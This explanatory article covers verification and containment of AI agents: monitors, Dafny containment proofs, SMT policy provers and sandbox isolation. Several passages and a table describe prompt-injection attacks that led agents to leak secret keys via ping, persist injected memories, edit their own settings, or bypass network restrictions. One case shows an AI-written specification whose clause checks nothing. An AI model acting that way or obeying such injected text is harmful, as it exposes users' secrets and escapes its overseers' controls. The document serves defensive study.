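# Static analysis and run-time verification of AI systems: isolation, tampering and conformance to specification

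## What the checks are for and how they work

An AI agent is an AI model that acts by calling tools, which are programs for tasks such as reading files, sending messages and making payments. Static analysis and run-time verification are two ways to check such a system. Static analysis examines code, a policy or a model without running it. Run-time verification compares what the system does, either as it runs or afterwards from a record, with a precise statement of what it may do. Both come from ordinary software engineering but are harder to apply to agents, because the component that picks the next action is a neural network that nobody wrote line by line.

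An AI agent might, for example, do the bookkeeping for a small firm. It is allowed to read the files in one folder, read the firm's incoming email, and pay invoices from the firm's bank account. Its most important rule is that an employee must approve every payment before the agent makes it.

### Three questions about the office agent

Isolation checks test whether the agent can reach anything it should not. Saltzer (1975) defined complete isolation as a division into compartments between which neither information nor control can flow. The office agent cannot be isolated in that sense, since it has to receive mail and send money, so in practice the checks look for channels other than those its owners left open, and often there are some. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, describes an attack on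 Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but not before running the network command "ping". Instructions in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and pass them to ping as part of an internet address, and the keys left the machine in the request to look up that address.

A separate question is whether anyone has tampered with the model, its code or its inputs. An attacker might replace the file of numbers that determines the model's behaviour, or edit the payment program. The easiest method by far is to email a prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material an agent reads and meant to make it act against its user's wishes. For example, an invoice might contain a line in white text stating that the supplier's bank account has changed. Prompt injections can also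 have lasting effects. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes another case, in which an injected instruction was saved in the "Memories" feature of the ChatGPT desktop app, and the app then kept sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server.

Conformance means that the agent follows its rules. An agent that nobody has tampered with, running in a perfectly sealed environment, may still pay an unapproved invoice because the model misread "looks fine, will check on Monday" as approval. Verifying isolation, integrity or conformance does not verify the other two.

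### Writing the rule down

Checking conformance requires a specification, a precise statement of what a system may, must or must not do. It also requires a trace, the ordered record of events in one run, such as tool calls and their results. With a trace $e_1, e_2, e_3, \ldots$ the payment rule becomes

$$\text{if } e_i = \text{pay}(x), \text{ then } e_j = \text{approve}(x) \text{ for some } j < i.$$

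Writing the formula requires decisions that the English sentence left open. If $x$ stands only for the invoice number, an attacker can change the bank account after the approval without violating the formula. If each approval should cover only one payment, the formula is wrong as it stands, because it lets the agent pay the same invoice twice.

It is also easy to write a policy that puts events in the wrong order. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for checking agents against policies of this kind, and one of its sample policies concerns approval for software releases. As defined, the policy requires approval after a release and before the next one. A release made in the morning and approved in the afternoon therefore satisfies it, though most managers probably expect approval to come before the release.

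### Static analysis: all runs at once

Testing alone gives limited assurance about an agent. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system runs for $n$ hours without a failure, and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will survive another $n$ hours are about even. By this reasoning, it would take about 115,000 years of testing to show that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, which is roughly the standard for critical failures in airliners. An invoice agent does not need to be that reliable, but it has an adversary who looks for cases the tests left out.

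Static analysis doesn't require counting runs, because it involves reasoning about programs without running them (Møller and Schwartzbach, *Static Program Analysis*). Suppose the firm's developer has laid out the office agent as a chart of steps: read the mail, classify it, ask an employee for approval, pay. The developer later added a shortcut for regular suppliers that goes straight from classifying to paying. The analysis deletes every human approval step from the chart, then searches outward from the start. If the search can still reach the payment step, some path leads to a payment without approval, and the analysis prints that path.

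This is one of the checks in Agentproof, which extracts the chart automatically from agents built with any of four common programming frameworks. For rules that depend on a longer history, the tool turns the rule into a small state machine, with states such as "not yet approved", "approved" and "violated", and searches all reachable combinations of a step in the chart and a state of the machine. There are at most as many combinations as steps multiplied by states, so the search is quick. Xavier and colleagues tested 15 policies on 18 workflows and compared the results with ten random runs of each workflow. The static search found every violation of two common types of rule that the runs had exposed. It also found an email draft with no human review after it, which the runs had missed because none of them took that path. Xavier and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves, deliberately included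 defects, and kept each workflow to between 5 and 12 steps, so the experiment shows that the method works as designed but does not measure how often real agents have such gaps.

No analysis can answer such questions about all runs exactly for every program, so a static analysis works on a simplified model of the system, which usually allows more behaviour than the system itself. For example, if the shortcut for regular suppliers sits behind a condition that is never true, a search that treats every branch as possible will still report it, which is a false alarm. An analysis is sound if it never declares a system safe when its model of that system allows a violation. Cousot (2008) gives two aims: soundness, meaning that the analysis omits no error, and precision, meaning few or no false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since an analysis that rejects every program is sound. Xavier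 and colleagues treat every branch as possible, and they did not measure how many false alarms this causes.

Soundness also applies only to the model of the system, not to the system itself. For one of the four frameworks, Agentproof identifies a human approval step by looking for the word "human" in its name. An approval step named "manager sign-off" therefore causes a false alarm. A step named "human review" that involves no human would presumably pass, which is a worse error.

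### Run-time verification: one run exactly

A monitor is a program that reads a trace and reports or blocks violations of the specification. For the payment rule, it can be a very small program that keeps a list of approved invoices, empty at the start. When an approval arrives, the monitor adds the invoice to the list. When the agent requests a payment, the monitor checks whether the invoice is on the list. If it is, the monitor lets the payment go ahead and then removes the invoice from the list, so that each approval allows only one payment. If it isn't, the monitor raises an alarm or blocks the payment.

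Monitors can work during the run or afterwards from a log. The difference matters a good deal when money is involved, because a program that only reads the log finds a bad payment after the bank has sent it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that works during the run. It holds each tool call, works out the state that would result, and either blocks the call and tells the agent why, or lets it run and records the new state. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for programming agents, does the same one level lower, with the requests that a tool makes to the operating system, so a request it denies never takes effect. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor that can only allow or block an action can enforce only rules whose violation is visible in the events so far.

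A monitor checking a run still in progress may need more than two verdicts. *Towards the Combination of Model Checking and Runtime Verification on Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) uses three. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run obeys the rule, "violated" if every continuation breaks it, and "undecided" otherwise. For the payment rule, the monitor can reach "violated", and that verdict is final. It cannot reach "satisfied" while the agent can still pay, because a later payment might break the rule.

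The monitor is exact because it works on the real invoice, amount and order of events. It never raises an alarm over a path that the system cannot take, though it can still flag harmless payments if the rule is too broad. However, it checks only the events that actually occur. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues, 2019), a report from the run-time verification research community, describes the method as the precise analysis of a single trace at the expense of limited coverage. If no regular supplier sends an invoice for six months, the monitor raises no alarm about the faulty shortcut during that time, but the lack of alarms is no evidence that the shortcut is safe.

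The two methods therefore complement each other, and Ahrendt and colleagues list several ways to combine them. Arguably the most useful for agents is to have a monitor test, during the run, the assumptions behind a static analysis. If the analysis depends on only the payment program being able to reach the bank, a monitor on the network connection can raise an alarm when anything else does.

### The reference monitor

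A monitor gives little protection if the agent can bypass it. The standard account of what a protective monitor needs comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report to the US Air Force on computers that people with and without security clearance had to share. Anderson's panel assumed that one of the users was malicious and could write his own programs. It proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson required that the monitor always be invoked, that it be tamper-proof, and that it be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured.

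The reasons he gave still hold. If a user can alter the mechanism, its checks cannot be relied on. Any program exempt from it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. If the mechanism is too big to analyse, nobody can know that it works correctly in every case. His example of failure was GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but suspended that confinement for most of the time the operating system was working on the user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as an adequate reference monitor during that time, because with its supporting software it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. People hired to break into it had succeeded several times.

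The trusted computing base is the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold, and the third requirement is, in effect, that it be small. For an agent, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes the operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor in this base, but not the model. The guarantee on payments should hold however the model behaves, much as an operating system has to withstand any request from a hostile program. The rule therefore cannot be enforced by telling the model about it. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) explains that a rule in the prompt reaches the model in the same input as the untrusted text it is supposed to control, and that text can override the rule.

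Anderson stated that the reference monitor concept assumes the system has correctly identified its users, communications are secure and the hardware works. If a reference monitor accepts a forged approval, it will allow a fraudulent payment even though it enforces the payment rule correctly.

### Why a neural network resists both methods

In an ordinary payment program, an analyst can point to the line that requires approval, but a neural network has no such line because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights until the network does well on examples, and as Bloomfield and Rushby put it, the hope is that it will then do well on similar ones. Static analysis of agents therefore mostly covers the program around the network and assumes that the network may take any action that program allows. This works well when a developer has fixed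 the order of steps. If the model may call any tool at any moment, every step in the chart leads to every other, and the search will find that the agent can pay without approval. That result is correct but unhelpful, and the developer has to make the payment tool itself refuse unapproved payments.

Run-time verification is difficult for a different reason, which is that an agent's next step depends on what it has just read. The same request can produce different tool calls when the inbox contains different mail, so a thousand clean traces are weak evidence about the run in which a hostile email arrives. Rules are also harder to state. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* observes that agents combine tools as they go and produce sequences of operations with no fixed limit, while rules such as "do not share sensitive data" use words whose meaning depends on context. A monitor can establish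 that an approval came before the payment, but not whether the employee approved because the agent's summary of the invoice was misleading.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe two broad responses, with a spectrum between them. Engineers can surround the learned component with simpler guards that they fully understand, or they can seek assurance about the learned component itself. There are also six more specific views on where to place trust. The first is to trust the software that carries out the agent's actions, given a proof that it will not pay without an approval, whatever the model requests. The second is to trust a small isolation layer beneath the agent, descended from the "security kernel" that Anderson recommended, given a proof that nothing gets past it except through permitted channels. The third relies on provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what has handled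 it since, so that a stranger's email cannot supply the account number for a payment. The fourth relies on monitors that check every tool call against written rules, often together with the calls before it, as do many of the systems that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) surveys. The fifth is to verify the model itself, through mathematical guarantees about what the network will do across a whole range of inputs. The sixth puts authentication first, using cryptographic evidence that the model is the one the firm approved and that the machine running it has loaded the right software.

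## The case for proving the software that carries out an agent's actions

When an AI agent pays an invoice, the model only produces text requesting the payment, and an ordinary program reads that text and contacts the bank. Engineers wrote that program line by line, so they can prove things about it that nobody can yet prove about the model. Advocates of this approach accept that the model may be wrong or even hostile, and try to prove that the program will still refuse every forbidden action.

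### Why the model counts as untrusted

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the general argument for preventing forbidden actions at the action boundary, the set of interfaces through which an agent can affect anything outside itself. This applies whether the cause is an injected instruction, a mistake, or a goal that the model acquired in training. A forbidden action that the software blocks in time is not a security failure. The office agent could request a payment to a fraudster a hundred times without breaching security, provided that the software blocked every request.

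The alternative is to train the model to resist manipulation. The paper argues against relying on this partly because attackers repeatedly got past the defences that researchers built into image-recognition models, and have since done the same with language models without much extra effort. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) adds an argument about error rates. A monitor that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets 1% through. If each malicious email had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Real attackers may do better, because they can use optimisation methods to search for inputs that look harmless but still cause a violation.

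*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that defences inside the model, such as training, can substantially reduce successful attacks, and that controls outside it take engineering effort, slow the agent down and make it somewhat less useful. It recommends using both, so that the model plans and separate software allows or blocks each protected action. Engineers can also tighten written rules predictably. If the software enforces the rules correctly, removing a permission can never allow something that the old rules forbade, whereas retraining a model comes with no such guarantee.

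### Eleven attacks and five principles

The paper takes five principles from computer security. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires, so the office agent gets access to one folder rather than the whole disk. Tamper resistance and complete mediation match Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be tamper-proof and always invoked. Secure information flow means keeping sensitive data out of places that should not have it, even when each request along the way was legitimate. The last principle, which the paper calls "human weak link", is that designers should expect people to misread permission prompts, write rules too loosely and introduce bugs.

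The researchers then examined eleven attacks on real agents and marked which principles each one violated. All eleven violated secure information flow, so the table below lists only the other violations.

| Target | What the attack did | Other principles violated |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A hidden prompt in a message made the assistant find private data and conceal it in a link | Least privilege, complete mediation |
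| Devin (exposed ports) | A hidden prompt on a website made the programming agent publish its file system on the internet | Least privilege |
| ChatGPT Memories | A saved instruction sent the user's later conversations to the attacker | Tamper resistance |
| Amp | The programming agent edited its own settings file to allow the attacker's commands | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file led to a script running in the victim's browser and stealing a login token | Complete mediation |
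| Command-line tools ("Terminal DiLLMa") | The model's output contained control codes that the terminal carried out | Complete mediation |
| ChatGPT Operator | A page on GitHub led the browsing agent to copy personal details into the attacker's website | Human weak link |
| Devin (secrets) | A hidden prompt made the agent send secret keys out through its command line or browser | Least privilege |
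| Cursor | A malicious support ticket made the code editor leak keys | Least privilege |
| Claude Code | Instructions in a code file sent secret keys out through the ping command | Least privilege |
| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | A web page led the agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal | Least privilege, human weak link |

This is decent evidence that familiar design faults explain attacks on agents, but weaker evidence that the familiar remedies would work. The researchers chose and sorted the cases by judgement, and their written discussion of the Cursor case names two more violated principles than their table does. They also did not rebuild the eleven systems to see whether the attacks would fail. Some remedies look fairly simple. The Amp attack, for example, depended on the agent being able to write to its own settings file. Others do not exist yet. For the attack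 on ChatGPT Operator, the paper recommends sandboxing or information-flow controls, but says that building them for AI models remains an open problem.

Checking actions individually also works less well for secure information flow than for the other principles. Claude Code was allowed to read files and run ping, and a check of each action separately would have found nothing wrong. Tracking where data came from is a separate approach to this problem.

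### Proving a program safe for every possible request

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, formalize the position as a theorem and apply it to an agent framework, the program that calls the model, interprets its reply and runs the tools. They compare their approach to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control is lost.

Their method requires each of the model's requests to be a typed action, which has one of a few fixed forms, such as a payment with an invoice number, an account and an amount. They write the framework's logic in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and declare the model as a procedure with no body. The checker has only the procedure's return type to work with, so it accepts a proof only if the proof holds for every value of that type. Specialists call this "havoc" semantics. The proof therefore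 covers a well-trained model, a badly trained one and an attacker in full control of the model, because each can only return a value of that type.

Moon and Varshney describe the framework as a machine that moves from state to state. In state $s$ the model issues an action $a$. The software responds with a boundary event $e$, such as a request to the bank, and moves to a new state $s'$. A refused action produces an event with no effect. The safety policy is a predicate

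$$\Pi(s, a, e, s'),$$

which is true or false for each step. Because it mentions the event, it restricts what the software does to the outside world as well as what it writes in its own records.

For the office agent, let the state be the set $W$ of invoices that an employee has approved and the agent has not yet paid, and let $W'$ be the same set after the step. Each $x$ stands for an invoice number, account and amount together. The agent has two actions, ask$(x)$ and pay$(x)$. Asking can lead to the event approved$(x)$ or refused$(x)$, depending on the employee, and the method allows one action to have several possible outcomes. The policy has two clauses:

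$$e = \text{paid}(x) \;\Rightarrow\; x \in W \text{ and } x \notin W'$$

$$x \notin W \text{ and } x \in W' \;\Rightarrow\; e = \text{approved}(x)$$

The payment clause allows a payment only for an approved invoice, and uses up the approval. The approval clause lets an invoice enter $W$ only when the employee approves it. So if $W$ starts empty, every payment had its own earlier approval. The policy is checked only one step at a time, but it can enforce a rule about the whole history because the state records the relevant part of that history.

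### Refinement and the soundness theorem

This policy is easy to prove for a tiny program that keeps a set and checks membership. Real software is more complicated, and might keep the invoices in a database with a status for each one. Moon and Varshney therefore use two machines, a short abstract model $M$ and a detailed model $I$ of the implementation. They prove that the abstract model is safe and then that the implementation refines it, meaning that everything the implementation does corresponds to something the abstract model could do.

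The correspondence needs a relation $\mathcal{R}$ between the states of the two machines and a relation $\mathcal{Q}$ between their events. For the office agent, $\mathcal{R}$ holds when the invoices marked "approved" in the database are exactly those in $W$. $\mathcal{Q}$ pairs the abstract event paid$(x)$ with an actual request to the bank to pay $x$. Refinement then has three conditions:

- The starting states correspond: $(s_M^0, s_I^0) \in \mathcal{R}$. The database begins with no approved invoices, and $W$ begins empty.
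- Suppose $(s_M, s_I) \in \mathcal{R}$, and the implementation can respond to action $a$ with event $e_I$ and move to $s_I'$. Then the abstract model can respond to the same action with some event $e_M$ and move to some state $s_M'$, such that $(s_M', s_I') \in \mathcal{R}$ and $(e_M, e_I) \in \mathcal{Q}$.
- Safety carries over: if an abstract step satisfies $\Pi_M$, the implementation step that it matches satisfies $\Pi_I$.

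Most bugs would show up as violations of the condition on steps. Suppose the developer forgot to make the program change an invoice's status after paying it. The abstract model removes the paid invoice from $W$, but the database still lists it as approved, so the two states no longer correspond and Dafny rejects the proof. The bug is serious because the program would pay the same invoice again if the agent requested it.

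By the soundness theorem, if the abstract model satisfies its policy $\Pi_M$ for every sequence of actions, and the implementation refines it, then every step of the implementation satisfies $\Pi_I$, whatever chooses the actions. The proof is by induction on the length of the run. The two machines start in corresponding states. If they correspond after $i$ steps, then by the condition on steps there is an abstract step that uses the same action and leaves them corresponding after $i + 1$. Repeating this builds a complete abstract run with exactly the actions that the real model chose. Each step of that run satisfies $\Pi_M$ by assumption, so by the remaining condition each step of the implementation satisfies $\Pi_I$.

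This argument does not rely on the model's reasoning, which is its main attraction but also limits what the method can cover. Moon and Varshney restrict the method to rules about actions, events and states, and exclude properties such as truthfulness, which depend on what the model's words mean. If the office agent obtained an approval with a misleading summary, that approval would therefore still satisfy both clauses.

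### The PocketFlow test

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agent framework in which a developer lays out an agent as a chart of steps. They believe this is the first proof of its kind for an agent framework. The interface they verified had four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent could read files only inside its workspace folder, could call only the tools on an approved list, and had to stop after a set number of steps.

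Writing such specifications and proofs by hand takes a lot of expert labour, so Moon and Varshney built a pipeline in which the AI models Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 write them. Dafny checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the AI's reasoning in the proof itself. But an AI that has read the code may write a specification that simply describes what the code does. Any program satisfies a description of itself, so such a specification would forbid nothing. In the normal version of the pipeline, the step that writes the safety property therefore sees the interface and a template but not the code, a restriction they call an information barrier.

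Each specification then has to pass three checks before the final proof attempt. First, it must be valid Dafny that the tool can process within 30 seconds. Second, the pipeline removes nearly all of the proof's content, and the stripped version must fail. If it passes, the specification is too weak. Third, an AI model inserts a plausible error into the proof, and that version must also fail.

The pipeline ran four times on two workflows, with the information barrier on or off. One workflow reads files, and the other looks up documents to answer questions. Every path through the workflows passed all three gates, and Dafny accepted every final proof. Checking each path took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Each run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Dafny then translated the verified program into Python, and in tests that mixed permitted and forbidden actions,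 the Python version recorded only permitted events.

These results show that the method works on a real framework and that checking the proofs is quick, but not that the method scales. PocketFlow is, by its own description, 100 lines long, and Moon and Varshney say that the real engineering test is an interface with dozens of kinds of action and more complicated logic.

### A safety clause with nothing to check

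The most useful result was a failure in the workflow that looks up documents. The sensitive action there was opening a document, and the agent was supposed to open only documents on an approved list. The template had no entry for documents, only for tool calls and approved tools. With the information barrier on, the AI model treated each document as a tool call, so the clause about approved tools restricted which documents the agent could open. With the barrier off, the model had access to the code, which distinguished documents from tool calls, and it left the record of tool calls permanently empty. The specification still required every recorded tool call to be on the approved list, but because there were none, this clause was true in every state the program could reach and did not restrict which documents the agent could open.

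The same thing could easily happen with the office agent. Suppose the specification requires every entry in a list called "payments" to have an approval, but the program records its payments in a list called "transfers". The "payments" list stays empty, so the program satisfies this requirement no matter how many unapproved payments the agent makes.

This specification passed all three gates and Dafny accepted its proof, so it counts as one of the four successful runs. The gates missed the problem because they tested the central part of the proof and not whether each safety clause applied to anything. Moon and Varshney propose also checking that, for every clause, the program can reach a state where the clause applies to something. The version written behind the information barrier avoided the flaw in this workflow, but they do not regard the barrier as a remedy. Two workflows are too few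 to show how common such empty clauses would be. Still, "all proofs passed" is a weak summary of a system's safety unless someone has checked what each clause covers.

### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem concerns events in a model of the software. To apply it to a deployed agent, Moon and Varshney must assume effect exclusivity, which means that every effect the agent can have on the outside world passes through the typed actions and appears in the model as an event. If the office agent can also open its own network connection to the bank, an unapproved payment can go through even though the theorem remains true. The proof does not cover direct calls to other software, faults in Python or the operating system, or hardware failures. Moon and Varshney recommend putting a sandbox underneath to limit the damage from these. They class sandboxes as tested but not proved, although some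 hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, do have proofs.

Even without bugs, a developer can make the guarantee meaningless by adding a general shell command to the interface. Suppose the office agent gains an action run$(c)$, where $c$ is any text the computer will execute as a command. This is a valid typed action, and the proof may still succeed. But a command that contacts the bank and transfers money appears in the model as "ran a command", not "paid", so the payment clause does not apply to it.

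The policy could inspect $c$, but it would then have to predict what an arbitrary program will do, which no analysis can do exactly in all cases. It could instead permit only a list of commands considered harmless. Claude Code had such a list, but it wrongly included ping, so a proof that Claude Code enforced the list correctly would not have stopped that attack. The strength of the guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the developer will accept. An invoice agent can work with a handful of actions, but a programming agent would be much less useful if it could not run arbitrary commands.

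Moon and Varshney argue that their guarantee, unlike those based on training, does not weaken as models become more capable. This is true of the proof, which covers every possible sequence of actions. The argument is less convincing for effect exclusivity, because a more capable model is more likely to find a route that the developers overlooked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* considers this objection and cites a recent case in which OpenAI's agents bypassed network restrictions through a shared package service. It replies that the service broke complete mediation, so the case shows a faulty implementation rather than that containment is impossible. This is fair, but developers still have to find every such route before the agent does.

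### Checking changes to permissions

The PocketFlow policy was fixed before the agent started, which does not suit agents whose tasks change as they work. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs permission to write. A system that follows such changes has to decide repeatedly whether a new permission is safe to grant, and people who approve permissions all day may stop reading them carefully.

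NVIDIA's *OpenShell* runs each agent in a sandbox and sends its network requests through a supervisor, which compares them with a policy. A separate policy prover formally checks the policy itself. *What we have learned applying formal methods to control AI agents* (Watson, 2026) introduces this approach for long-running agents and cites the proving of access policies at Amazon Web Services as earlier work.

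The prover relies on an SMT solver, a program that takes a logical formula about things such as numbers and text and searches for values that make it true. If it finds some, it reports them. If it can show that there are none, it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable, which is a proof covering every possible value. OpenShell's *Maximum Policy Envelope Spike*, a note on an experimental version, shows how this applies to permissions. Someone responsible for security first approves a maximum policy. When a new candidate policy arrives, the solver, called Z3, looks for an action that the candidate allows and the maximum does not:

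$$\exists x : \text{candidate}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{maximum}(x).$$

An action $x$ consists of the program making the request, the server and port it contacts, the type of connection, the method (such as reading or sending) and the path on the server.

Suppose the office agent's maximum policy lets its accounting program read anything on the bank's server. The agent needs bank statements and proposes a permission to make any kind of request to that server. The solver could return an action in which the accounting program sends data to the path "/payments", which gives the reviewer a concrete example of how the proposal exceeds the maximum. If the agent instead proposes only to read paths that begin with "/statements", no such action $x$ exists. The solver can prove this for all such paths at once, although there are infinitely many and testing could never cover them all.

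The type of connection matters for the same reason that the shell command did. OpenShell can inspect ordinary web requests and tell reading from sending, but a raw network connection can carry anything. In the experimental version, a maximum that covers inspected requests therefore does not cover a raw connection to the same server. An earlier version, from *feat(prover): add native Rust policy prover with Z3 solver* (zredlined, 2026), checked more broadly whether data can leave the sandbox and whether the agent can write where the policy intends it only to read.

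OpenShell also uses the prover to reduce the number of decisions people have to make. After the sandbox blocks a request, the agent can propose a narrow new permission. If the prover finds nothing of concern, the system can approve the proposal automatically, and the agent tries again. Otherwise, the proposal waits for a person to review it.

Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes NVIDIA's test of its controls against hostile agents. The agents tried to gain write access to a protected code repository in ten 30-minute sessions and two two-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The error illustrates why a fixed check should follow an AI reviewer, but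 it is not good evidence for the prover in particular. The article does not identify which part of OpenShell rejected the policy, and the proposal's faulty format alone may have caused the rejection. NVIDIA also ran the test on its own product.

Google offers a similar tool for rules written in CEL, a small language for conditions in software policies. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes using it to check whether a rewritten rule means the same as the original. One example is a rule that allows network ports 80 and 443 on production systems. Someone might shorten it to "production and port 80, or port 443". Because CEL applies "and" before "or", the shorter rule also allows port 443 on systems that are not in production. A solver would find this difference, which a few tests on production systems would miss.

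### What a proof about a policy leaves unproved

A proof that a policy stays within its maximum does not cover the software that enforces the policy. If OpenShell's supervisor had a bug and let through a request that the policy forbids, the solver's answer would still be correct. Containment verification proves that the software enforces a given policy, but does not check the policy itself. A developer who wanted both guarantees would need both proofs, and would also need to show that the same policy is used in both, with the same meaning.

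The translation from policy to formula can also be wrong. Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, warns that small mistakes in it can silently make an analysis unsound and that testing alone rarely catches them. Her remedy for Cedar, a permission language at Amazon Web Services, is to prove the translator correct as well. Policies can also interact. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, modelled the whole engine because a large authorisation system combines several types of policy, while several earlier methods analysed policies individually.

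Some permissions may have no translation. The experimental version of OpenShell does not yet model explicit deny rules, ranges of network addresses, or requests made through MCP, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It rejects policies that depend on these. This is the safe choice, but the prover cannot yet help with many policies that developers would want to use.

Finally, the maximum policy can allow a harmful action. Once the office agent has permission to send requests to the bank's payment address, the policy allows every payment it makes there, including one to a fraudster. The experimental formula describes an action by its program, server, port, connection type, method and path. None of these shows whether an employee has approved the invoice, so the solver cannot check the firm's most important rule. Enforcing that rule requires a policy whose state includes the approvals,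 like the set $W$, and software that checks the policy before every payment.

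## The case for a small, proved isolation layer

A proof that the payment software refuses unapproved payments is useful only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. The system underneath has to ensure this, even when the agent runs code that an attacker wrote. Developers usually rely on a sandbox, an environment that limits what the programs inside it can reach. Many sandboxes depend on millions of lines of code that nobody has proved correct, and a single bug there can let a program escape. Advocates of a proved isolation layer want programs to be kept apart by a component small enough to prove correct.

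### What ordinary sandboxes trust

A program opens files and sends data through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The lightest sandboxes restrict the system calls a program may make. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox of this kind for code that agents run on developers' own computers. Before the program starts, Sandlock gives the Linux kernel the rules that never change, such as which folders the program may write to. The kernel refers certain calls to a supervisor, a separate program that applies the rules that depend on what the sandboxed program does later.

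To connect to a server, a program passes the kernel a pointer to the server's address, which is stored in the program's own memory. Sandlock's supervisor copies the address once, checks the copy, and uses it to make the connection itself. If the supervisor instead approved the original address and let the kernel proceed, the kernel would read the memory again, and another part of the program could have replaced the address with an attacker's in the meantime.

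Containers, such as Docker's, give each program its own view of the files, processes and network, but all containers on a machine share one kernel. gVisor puts a second kernel, run as an ordinary program, between the sandboxed program and the machine's real kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own kernel) that a hypervisor keeps apart from other virtual machines. The start-up times below come from Wang and Zheng, who built Sandlock and so have an interest in the comparison.

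| Type of sandbox | Example | Main software to trust | Approximate start-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Sandlock | The machine's kernel and the supervisor | 6 ms |
| Container | Docker | The machine's kernel and the container software | 300 ms |
| Second kernel | gVisor | The second kernel, and the part of the machine's kernel that it uses | 200 ms |
| MicroVM | Firecracker | The hypervisor, including the kernel it is part of | 100 ms |

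Start-up time matters because an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute. But the faster option here also relies on more software being correct. Wang and Zheng assume that the machine's kernel works correctly and exclude attacks that exploit its flaws. If a sandboxed program can trigger a serious kernel bug, it may be able to run its own code with the kernel's powers. It could then bypass the sandbox's rules, because the kernel enforces them.

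A microVM makes such an attack harder, because a program that takes over the kernel inside the virtual machine still has to get past the hypervisor. But Firecracker uses KVM, a hypervisor built into Linux. *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* reports that KVM and Linux together have more than 2 million lines of code, and that proving about 9,000 lines of another kernel, seL4, took ten person-years. At that rate, proving 2 million lines would take more than 2,000 person-years, while Linux developers kept changing the code.

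### How a small core can control a large hypervisor

Most of a hypervisor does not need to be trusted with the contents of a virtual machine. Each virtual machine uses memory addresses as if it had a computer to itself, and the processor translates these into real locations using a table kept for that virtual machine. Suppose virtual machine A runs the office agent and virtual machine B belongs to a stranger. If B's table has no entry leading to A's memory, no program in B can read that memory.

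The software that controls the memory-mapping tables controls which memory each virtual machine can reach. A small core can keep that control and require the rest of the hypervisor to request every change. The core must also protect a virtual machine's register contents when it pauses, and stop devices such as network cards from writing directly into the wrong memory. The remaining software, which shares out processor time and simulates disks, can then be large and full of bugs without exposing a virtual machine's data. A bug there could still stop a virtual machine from running, since this kind of isolation does not guarantee it any processor time.

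### Noninterference

To prove that the core works, engineers need a precise statement of what "apart" means. The usual one is noninterference, a mathematical version of Saltzer's idea of compartments between which no information flows. Write $s \sim_B t$ if the states $s$ and $t$ of the whole computer look the same to B, so that they may differ in A's private data but not in anything B can observe. Now run the system from two such starting states, $s_0$ and $t_0$. Noninterference requires that

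$$s_0 \sim_B t_0 \;\Rightarrow\; s_i \sim_B t_i \text{ for every } i,$$

where $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the states after $i$ steps. It is enough to prove that a single step never makes two states that look the same to B look different. The result for whole runs follows by induction.

Suppose the firm's bank balance, stored in A, is £10,000 in $s_0$ and £90,000 in $t_0$, and everything else is equal. B must observe the same things in both runs. This rules out both direct reads of the balance and indirect leaks. For example, if the hypervisor took back some of A's memory and gave it to B without erasing it, B would find different numbers there in the two runs. Integrity is the same idea in the other direction, so nothing B does may change A's private data.

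Strict noninterference would make most virtual machines useless. When A saves an encrypted file, the software that simulates the disk receives bytes that depend on A's private data, so it would receive different bytes in two runs with different data. Engineers therefore permit certain flows. Li and colleagues' proof replaces each intentionally released value with a number from a "data oracle", an imaginary source whose output depends only on the state of whatever reads it. This removes the permitted flow from the comparison, so any remaining difference is a leak. But the proof does not establish that the permitted flows are harmless, and it could still succeed if engineers mistakenly listed an unencrypted password as an intended release.

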